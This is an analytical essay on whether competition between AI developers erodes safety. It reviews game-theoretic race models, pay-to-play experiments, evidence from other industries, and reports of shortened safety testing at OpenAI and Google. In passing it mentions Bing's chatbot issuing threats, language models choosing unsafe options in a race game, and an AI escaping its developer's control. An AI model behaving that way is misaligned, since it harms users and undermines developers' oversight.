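In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams can make the race more dangerous. The equilibrium safety level for n teams with enmity e is μ/(ne). If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, four face a 50 percent chance of disaster, and eight face a 75 percent chance. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win without cutting corners, so it has less to lose by cutting them.

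Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely if it gets there first. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

A much simpler example shows why. Suppose several firms have equal budgets, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. The winner's AI is unsafe with a probability equal to the share of its budget that went to speed. A safe AI earns the winner $100 billion, and an unsafe one costs every firm $100 billion. In equilibrium:

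| Number of firms | Budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | $20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −$9 billion |

All four firms in the last row would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by quitting alone. If one left, the other three would still create a 25 percent risk of disaster, so the firm that left would expect to lose $25 billion instead of $9 billion. Wioletta Dziuda, who helped create the budget model, told the public policy school where Dziuda teaches (UChicago Harris, 2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

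The critical number of firms in this example is three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model. In that model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the threshold and more dangerous when it is above.

A likely reason is that a firm that doesn't finish today is still in the race. If each firm expects to benefit from the race, extra resources bring that benefit sooner, so a firm has less reason to gamble on finishing now. If every firm expects the race to leave it worse off, extra resources bring the loss sooner, so a firm has more reason to hurry in the hope of at least being the winner. Limiting access to chips could therefore backfire with two developers but help with six. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have the resources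 for both safety and progress.

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is weak, because new AI developers usually bring their own investors and chips, which adds to the total as well as dividing it. Gan assumes instead that each company keeps its own computing power however many others there are. Under this assumption, two racing companies devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, the figures are 50 percent and 75 percent, and with four they are 95 percent and 81 percent. Adding a fifth company changes neither figure, because the first four already devote as much as they can to capability research.

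These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of companies. Gan also tries assuming that each company adds a fixed amount of danger. With two companies, each then rejects any month of delay worth less than about 7.5 percent. The threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three companies, then falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. It falls because each newcomer has some value of its own whoever wins, so the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's total value. Individual companies may therefore race less hard when there are many of them, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies, because more companies are building dangerous models.

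The number of companies also affects how rivals respond when one slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, if one company slows slightly, the others follow only when the prize is large enough. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what a company is worth without it, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

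All this seems to favour fewer developers, but that would also concentrate control. In Gan's baseline, merging three companies into two would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Merging them into one would lower it to 6 percent, but that company would have no rival able to check it. Choi and colleagues point to a more ordinary danger, that one flaw could disrupt banks and hospitals all at once if they all rely on the same few models.

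None of these models includes the harm an unchecked winner could do with safe AI. Someone who fears a dictator more than an accident could accept all of their results and still want more developers. In Gan's baseline, a common rule for three companies also brings the risk down to 6 percent, which suggests that a monopoly isn't necessary. But governments would have to be able to enforce that rule, whereas a monopolist would slow down out of self-interest.

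### Danger and the pace of safety work

In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, more dangerous technology can lead to a calmer race. How dangerous it has to be depends partly on safety research, which in the model advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Firms that have not yet gone beyond what safety research can handle can avoid all danger by "pacing", or advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

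Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and safety research moves at half that speed. A firm that races then gains an extra half-year of development every year. If both firms race, each gains 15 percent a year from its own extra progress and loses 10 percent from its rival's, a net gain of about 5 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research.

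If that risk is below 5 percent a year, racing is better for both firms even if they decide together. Between 5 and 15 percent, both would rather pace. But if one races anyway, the other would lose 15 percent of its profits by slowing down, to avoid a risk of less than 15 percent. Both pacing and racing are therefore equilibria. Above 15 percent, a firm in the lead does better by slowing down at least for a while, even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

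Premise 4 therefore fails when the danger is low, because the firms are racing at a speed that suits them both, though it may not suit the public.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less progress. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed, the two cut-offs would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. Patience also helps if the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, because the worst risks then lie in the future. A developer that has to raise money by spring may care little about those risks. A pause is also easier to sustain if it starts early. If models are already far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for it to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the leader may prefer to keep racing.

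Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can't change the speed of safety research, which is set in advance. Their result doesn't rule out an effect found in Gan's model, where companies respond to more productive safety research by putting more computing power into capability, which cancels some of the benefit. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. If a regulator makes every company use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the companies put all the rest into capability. The chance of catastrophe then falls to about 54 percent, compared with the 4 percent they could reach if they used the same share for safety and chose their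 speed jointly.

Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. A shared catastrophe doesn't reduce the advantage of going first, so making the catastrophe worse only widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm can slow down, see whether the other does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Greater danger therefore slows a race only if rivals can see each other's restraint and respond to it in time.

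### What rivals know about each other

A developer can use a new AI model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh examine a version of their theoretical model of the race in which each firm sees only what the other has released. If a firm secretly races for six months while safety research moves at half the firm's speed, it builds a lead of three months' development before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but may never catch up.

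The delay in detection matters only when the danger is moderate, and then the firms can pace only if the delay is short. When the danger is low, they don't pace at all, and when it is high enough, they can pace despite any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Tan, however, finds that inspections slow the race during development but destabilize its last stage, when one side might break away and deploy.

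*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop advancing their technology. In the model, the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning money from what they have built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both eventually stop, but often later than a firm without an active rival would. In one of the paper's numerical examples, competing firms stop after about 3.5 units of time, compared with about 1.9 for a firm whose rival never started.

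If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, it keeps racing, so the rival loses ground and the danger continues. Both may then prefer to race forever, which in this model makes disaster certain. Faster detection usually helps, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting, so each can let the other stop first, knowing it will soon find out. If the firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore prevent an immediate stop that would otherwise have been possible, though still better monitoring makes it possible again.

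The 2013 model's result on information is much bleaker. Armstrong and colleagues found that the more the teams know about each other, the greater the danger. In the earlier example with four teams, a μ of 1 and enmity of 0.25, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability all take full precautions. In a second case, everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the second by 0.05.

If the leader took full precautions, the second team could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.95. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.95 to it, compared with 0.75 for losing to a safe leader. The leader would respond by cutting its own precautions, and both teams would keep cutting until the leader's safety level reached 0.2. They would stop at that point because the second team could win only with a safety level below 0.15, which would be worth no more to it than losing. The chance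 of disaster would then be 80 percent. Averaged over all the leads that might arise among four teams, the chance is about 39 percent, compared with zero when the teams have no information.

The 2013 and 2026 results differ because the competitors learn different things. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close the contest is, and then each chooses its precautions once. Two teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut in precautions could decide the race. In the 2026 models, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down, and they can still respond. A public ranking of AI models shows how close the contest is, while an inspector's report that a company has stopped training shows that a rival has slowed down. It would probably be safest for inspectors to confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

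*AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the 2013 finding could do harm if developers took it as advice. They might become more secretive, which would give them less reason to trust each other.

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every company publishes its capability findings immediately, because they all advance together and none can get ahead. Each company's research then makes every company's models more dangerous, so each takes the whole danger into account when choosing its speed. The companies slow down as much as they would under the best common rule. Real companies are much less open, publishing late and keeping some findings to themselves. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings too.

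### Letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues model two companies that each have a new AI system and can release it now or test it for one more period. An unsafe system causes harm when released, but the company can then withdraw it.

Suppose each period lasts a year, and a safe model earns $10 billion a year for a company that has the market to itself. An unsafe model costs its developer $10 billion in damages. If both companies release, they share the profits or the damages. The two models use the same methods, so either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55 percent. A year of testing would show whether they are safe. A company's expected profit over two years depends on the share of the market that a company releasing early keeps once the other enters.

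| Choices | Early release keeps 90% | Keeps 65% | Keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Only this company releases early | 3.05 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| Both release early | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Only the rival releases early | 0.45 | 1.58 | 1.80 |

With a 90 percent share, each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does. Both therefore skip the test and earn $1.75 billion each instead of $2.25 billion. With a 65 percent share, early release pays only if the rival also releases early, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both rush, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. With a 60 percent share, testing is always better.

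AI developers have held only short leads over each other since 2023, which suggests that releasing a model early often preserves only a modest advantage. Executives who expect this to continue would find testing before release more attractive.

Similar technology increases the pressure to release early. A head start matters only if the rival later has a safe model to sell, and when both companies use the same methods, a company whose own model is safe can be sure that the rival will have one too. If the safety of one model were unrelated to the safety of the other, a 90 percent share would no longer be enough to make a company release early against a rival that tests.

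Similarity between models can also delay releases, because one company's release reveals whether the other's model is safe. Suppose the models have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, testing catches only three quarters of unsafe models, and an early release keeps 60 percent of the market. If both companies release early, each expects to earn $1 billion, compared with $0.69 billion if both test. But a company that waits while its rival releases expects $1.6 billion, because it learns from the rival's result without risking damages. The company that releases first expects only $0.4 billion, so neither goes first, although both would earn more if they released together.

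This delay is bad for the companies but may be good for everyone else. If an unsafe model would do far more harm than its developer has to pay for, the public will usually want both companies to test first.

The model's weakest assumption is that a company can stop the harm from an unsafe AI by withdrawing it. This is realistic for a chatbot on the developer's own servers that gives dangerous advice, but not for an open-weight model or an AI that escapes its developer's control. The assumption matters because a rival must survive a bad release to learn from it.

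### Which game the developers are playing

The release example with a 90 percent share is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With a 65 percent share, it is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter will go after the stag if they trust the other to do the same. With a 60 percent share, it is what game theorists call a harmony game, because caution is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

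People who think a country or company has to race often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that the benefits of racing may be smaller than people think. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that what kind of game the race is depends on how likely disaster is.

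In the essay's model, each of two sides can build superintelligence or stop. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one side wins with a safe AI, it gains as much as the other loses. If the winner loses control of its AI, both suffer a disaster. For example, winning might be worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90, with each side equally likely to win if both build. The first two columns of numbers below follow this model. The last column adds the risk that the losing side's AI also causes a disaster, which the author raises in reply to a comment.

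| Choices | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk | 20% risk from each AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 | −32.4 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 | −26 |

At a 5 percent risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped. At 20 percent it becomes a stag hunt, since a side that trusts its rival to stop would rather stop too. If each AI carries its own 20 percent risk, building a second one raises the total risk to 36 percent, and stopping is then best even if the rival builds.

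In the essay's model, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad disaster would be. This threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 25 percent if it is three times as bad, and 50 percent if it is equally bad. Dario Amodei has estimated the chance of something going very badly wrong at 10 to 25 percent, which would put Anthropic in a stag hunt if he thinks disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. A commenter on the essay points out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

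The essay also assumes that the winner gains what the loser loses, which fits a struggle for power better than a market. If the loser lost less than the winner gained and the risk was low enough, both sides would prefer racing to stopping, so the race would not be a dilemma for them, much like the low-danger case in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Payoff tables like these describe a single choice, but developers can respond to each other for years. This can lead them to hold back even when racing would be the better choice in a one-off contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each threatens to race forever if the other speeds up. This threat works when both firms expect to do better by keeping to the safe pace than by racing, and when each can detect soon enough that the other has sped up.

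In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. As Fudenberg and Koh report, Hassabis replied, "I think so", and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." These answers fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that knew its rivals had stopped would keep going to get ahead. But Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In a pure stag hunt, the companies would need proof that the others had stopped but no penalties, since nobody who trusted the others would want to restart. Amodei may therefore doubt that every competitor would keep to a pause without being forced to. Neither man risked anything by answering as he did, because nobody was offering such a pause.

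## Experiments on racing, and evidence from other fields

Experiments that pay people according to their choices provide better evidence than executives' answers in interviews, as do fields where competitors already race and outsiders can measure the quality of their work.

### Racing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which took them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. Players also earned up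 to 2.4 points per round, and always earned more in a round by choosing Unsafe.

Unsafe development could cause a setback that wiped out the winner's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

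Even in the most dangerous version, a player can do better by occasionally choosing Unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race by half a step and raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points, even with a 10 percent risk of a setback. Choosing Unsafe in all nine rounds raises that risk to 90 percent and lowers expected earnings to about 12 points.

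Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced.

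With a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The lower risk may not explain the difference from the 60 percent version. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results, and about 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. In an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference could easily be due to chance.

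Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four simple strategies, and it predicts a much sharper response. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, its only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy the other's last move. Two players who did this would never choose Unsafe, but real players chose it more than half the time. This is slight evidence that fear for themselves may not be enough to make executives careful, although people may think harder about losing their lives than about losing £2.

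### Copying a rival, and falling behind

After the two predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Patterns found this way are less reliable than confirmed predictions, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The table shows the main patterns under three statistical models. A positive number means that Unsafe becomes more likely, and p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect.

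| What came before the choice | Exploratory model | Same model, allowing for the player's first move | Pre-registered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.64 (p = 0.001) | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | 0.28 (p = 0.057) |
| The player was one step further ahead | −0.24 (p = 0.113) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |

The numbers are changes in the logarithm of the odds. For a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe, 0.61 would raise that chance to about 65 percent, and 0.28 to 57 percent. The effect of a rival's last move is positive in every model. It is larger in simpler exploratory models, up to 0.86, but shrinks by more than half in the pre-registered one, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Without that adjustment, two reckless players will often seem to be copying each other when they would have chosen Unsafe anyway.

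The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is statistically significant (p < 0.05) in only one of the three models, and it applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. The estimates are reversed when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who fell behind also had little to lose because the setback threatened only winners, whereas a real developer in third place can cause a disaster as easily as the leader can.

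The design limits what the experiment can show about the wider argument. Reckless players endangered only themselves, so the experiment could not test whether people neglect a shared hazard. The prize was 100 points in every version, so the results don't show whether a larger prize makes people race harder. Everyone played against a rival, so the results also don't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

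The tendency to rush when a rival rushes may well carry over to AI companies. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so. This pattern fits the stag hunt described earlier better than a contest in which everyone rushes regardless of what others do.

### When language models play

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but it behaved differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people would do next, but it was of little use in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

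It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. They report this test only for Qwen, so the other models may have followed the game better.

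Describing the company's executive in the prompt as bold rather than cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, so it didn't become steadily less careful as rivals were added, although adding players also changed the payoffs.

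These results are poor evidence about how AI companies behave, because people run the companies and a model's choices depend so heavily on a sentence in its prompt. They are also a reason not to replace human participants with language models in studies of racing. The results would be more relevant if a company let AI agents decide how much testing to do, because the company's instructions might then largely determine how careful the agents were.

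### Scientists who race to publish

Real research groups also race to determine protein structures, like the two university groups in the earlier example. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of results from researchers around the world. The archive records when teams did their work and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers can judge quality without relying on a paper's reputation.

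Hill and Stein counted a structure as contested if separate teams were working on the same protein at the same time. They also estimated how important each protein had looked beforehand, using facts such as its type, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins near the top of this ranking were contested about 10 percent of the time, against 6 percent for those near the bottom. Teams finished the structures of the top-ranked proteins two and a half months faster, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to the bottom quarter.

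Important proteins might be harder to work out, but allowing for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. As a better check, Hill and Stein looked at structures from publicly funded groups whose task was to map many different proteins and who published only about a fifth of their results in journals. These groups had less reason to care about being first, and they spent slightly longer on important proteins. The quality of their structures also fell for important proteins, but less steeply. If competition explains the difference between these groups and other researchers, it makes teams finish important proteins more than four months faster and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

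One of Hill and Stein's results fits this account less well. Contested structures took about five months less than uncontested ones, but their quality wasn't measurably lower. Hill and Stein reply that the fear of a rival causes the rush, and that many researchers feared rivals who didn't exist. They therefore compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species, which attract less competition. The extra competition appears to shorten the work by two months and lower quality by 0.2 standard deviations, provided that human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason.

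They also surveyed 309 structural biologists and told a random half to imagine that another team was very probably working on the same project. These researchers said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they had no rival. Their score for planned checks was only 3.4 percent lower, though the reduction was larger for repeating key experiments. Answers from more than 8,000 scientists in various fields followed much the same pattern. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the more competitive projects were harder.

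This is the best evidence from outside AI that competition can make careful people hurry. It also suggests that the prize needn't be large. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, so even second place was worth a good deal. Even a short lead may therefore make AI developers hurry, especially if executives overestimate what it is worth.

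The consequences of rushing are less comparable. Other scientists later improved most of the rushed structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A poor structure can delay a new drug, but scientists can repeat the experiment and replace it, whereas a developer cannot undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. On the other hand, an AI developer whose customers notice mistakes at once may have a stronger reason to be careful than a biologist whose mistakes emerge years later.

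### Pay that rewards risk

Neither the players nor the biologists expected to become rich. Studies of executive pay address wealth more directly, but they compare ways of paying people rather than levels of competition.

Many of these studies concern stock options, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an executive has options to buy shares at $100, which is also their current price. If a gamble raises the price to $150, the executive gains $50 per option. If it lowers the price to $50, the options merely expire worthless, while a shareholder loses $50 per share. The executive therefore has a reason to take gambles that a shareholder would refuse.

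Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found that companies that paid their chief executives more in options were more likely to recall products and had more recalls, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) found a similar pattern in workplace safety in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*. They measured how much a chief executive's wealth rises when the share price becomes more volatile. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 6.7 percent more workplace violations and 5.5 percent higher penalties.

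Reckless companies might be more likely to pay their chief executives in options, in which case the pay wouldn't be the cause of the violations. To test this, Chircop and colleagues looked at a change in US accounting rules that made options less attractive to companies. Violations became fewer and less severe after the change, according to the University of Exeter's *Awarding stocks to CEOs can increase workplace misconduct*. Companies with many violations were also more profitable, which may explain why boards keep paying chief executives this way. Workers bear much of the harm while shareholders collect the profit, as we would expect from premise 3.

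Attempts to change bankers' pay have had mixed results. After the financial crisis, US regulators pressed banks to tie pay to longer-term results and to reward risk-taking less. Da, James and Palia (2025), in *Impact of Increased Regulatory Focus on CEO Pay and Bank Risk*, conclude that the reforms reduced bank risk. But Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found no evidence that a cap on bankers' bonuses made the affected banks safer, and several of their measures showed more risk. The banks had raised fixed salaries to compensate, which protected executives from the results of bad decisions.

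Much of this evidence applies less directly to Anthropic. Its staff's options let them buy shares so cheaply that the share price would have to fall by more than 96 percent before the holder of an average option stopped losing money from further falls, so the option works much like a share. The founders own their shares outright. Both groups would lose heavily if a bad release destroyed the company, but like other shareholders they would bear little of the harm to outsiders. New options to buy shares at the current price would bring back the one-sided incentive these studies describe.

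### When competition went with better safety

Competition may have improved safety in nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of the commercial reactors in the United States passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make a quick profit.

Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared these reactors, before and after they were sold, with those that stayed with regulated utilities. The sales were followed by 17 percent fewer unplanned changes in power, 46 percent fewer fires and 35 percent fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Workers' average exposure to radiation fell by 18 percent. The estimates for accidents and enforcement are imprecise, but they make a moderate increase in either unlikely. The two groups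 had followed similar trends before the sales, and the sold reactors also produced more electricity afterwards.

Hausman's explanation is that unplanned shutdowns became more expensive for the owner. A regulated utility could pass some of the cost on to its customers. A company in a competitive market lost income for every hour its reactor was down, so good maintenance protected its profits as well as public safety.

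Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, question how large the improvement was. After correcting what they regard as errors in the methods and data of earlier research, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Even a null result would be encouraging, because it would mean that competition did not make these reactors less safe by that measure.

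AI developers share some of this incentive. A developer can lose business quickly if its model fails often, leaks a customer's data or deletes a company's files. But reactor owners had less to fear from a delay. An owner that shut down for a month of repairs lost a month's sales but could then sell electricity at the market price again, while an AI developer that waits a month may lose customers to a rival. The government also inspected every reactor and could penalise unsafe operators, regardless of who owned the reactor.

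Fires and shutdowns are common enough to count, but Hausman could not directly observe the risk of a meltdown. An owner may work hard to prevent faults that interrupt sales but spend too little on preventing a disaster that would cost the public far more than the company is worth. Competition could likewise make AI models more reliable in daily use without making a catastrophe less likely.

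## Testing time, release dates and models held back

The US government counts fires and emergency shutdowns at nuclear reactors, but most public information about how long developers test AI models comes from company announcements, leaks and a few outside testers. Anyone judging premise 5 therefore has to examine individual cases.

### What would show that a rival caused the haste

Companies launch AI models so often that many launches fall close together by chance. If a developer has four rivals that each release six models a year at random times, a date picked at random has about a 37 percent chance of falling in the week after a rival's launch.

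Short tests are ambiguous too. Better tools can save time, and the new model may differ only slightly from one that testers already know well. More frequent releases can also shorten each test without reducing the total testing time. A tester who gets two weeks with each of six models in a year has as much time in total as one who gets six weeks with each of two.

Evidence that competition made a company careless is strong if it is much more common at companies where this happened than at others. Suppose the odds are even to begin with, and that 80 percent of companies made careless by competition have short tests, against 60 percent of other companies. Learning that a company's tests were short then raises the probability that competition made it careless only from 50 to 57 percent. An internal memo telling staff to skip a test because a rival has just launched might be found at 20 percent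 of the first group and 1 percent of the second. Finding such a memo would raise the probability from 50 to 95 percent.

Coincidences of timing are therefore much weaker evidence than internal documents, testimony from people who lose something by giving it, or a launch date that moves just after a rival's release. But a moved date shows only that the company hurried. A company that launches two weeks early by dropping an advertising campaign has raced without taking any extra risk, so premise 5 also needs evidence that safety work suffered.

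### Days to test o3

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. OpenAI released its new model, o3, five days after the report.

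According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. All three had released a major model in the two months before o3.

METR, the outside evaluator, supports part of this account, writing that it had "relatively little time" with o3. According to techtwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR had spent longer on o1, OpenAI's previous flagship.

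OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, and the comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance in 2023, whereas o3 was a stronger version of a kind of model that OpenAI had already released. But automation inside OpenAI doesn't explain why METR had less time, since OpenAI could have sent METR the model earlier or released it later. Some problems also take time to find. One GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

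That spring, Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that the head of OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks had quietly left that role weeks earlier. This is less useful evidence than the story about shortened tests, because it may have been an ordinary job change. He announced that he had become an intern at the company because he wanted to get back to building things.

The o3 case is good evidence that testers had less time and fair evidence that competition was one reason, although the sources who gave that reason were anonymous. Nobody has shown that o3 caused harm that longer testing would have prevented.

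In an earlier case, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Within days the company had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot was producing threats and declarations of love. In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, staff told the *Washington Post*, to meet a launch date one day before Google's developer conference.

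### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. Anyone could use the model for free within days, but Google took about three weeks to publish a short model card. It had promised governments that it would publish this kind of information.

xAI and Anthropic had both released strong models in February, so Google had rivals to answer. Its stated reason for the delay was that the release was experimental. Google planned to publish the card when the model became generally available, and said it had already tested the model for safety.

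Calling a free public product experimental is a poor excuse for withholding its test results. But a late report doesn't mean the tests were late or short. The company still has to write the report and get lawyers to approve it, and it may give that work a low priority whatever its rivals are doing.

Counting late reports across the industry wouldn't show whether competition causes the delays either. A developer that publishes late 40 percent of the time, whether or not a rival has just launched, is careless about its promises, but the race isn't making it late. If it published late 60 percent of the time after a rival's launch and 20 percent of the time otherwise, competition would be a much better explanation.

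### OpenAI's "code red"

Late in 2025, OpenAI moved a release date after Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November. On 1 December, Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", which moved people and computing power to ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. Goldman (2025) notes in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI was then counting on raising another $100 billion.

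OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It had planned the release for later in the month but moved it up in response to Gemini 3, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*. The gap between releases also shrank. GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, based on dates in Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1.

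Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, also reports that business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which means that OpenAI had finished it before Altman's memo. Simo told reporters that the company works on several models at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), so a short gap between two releases doesn't mean that either was rushed.

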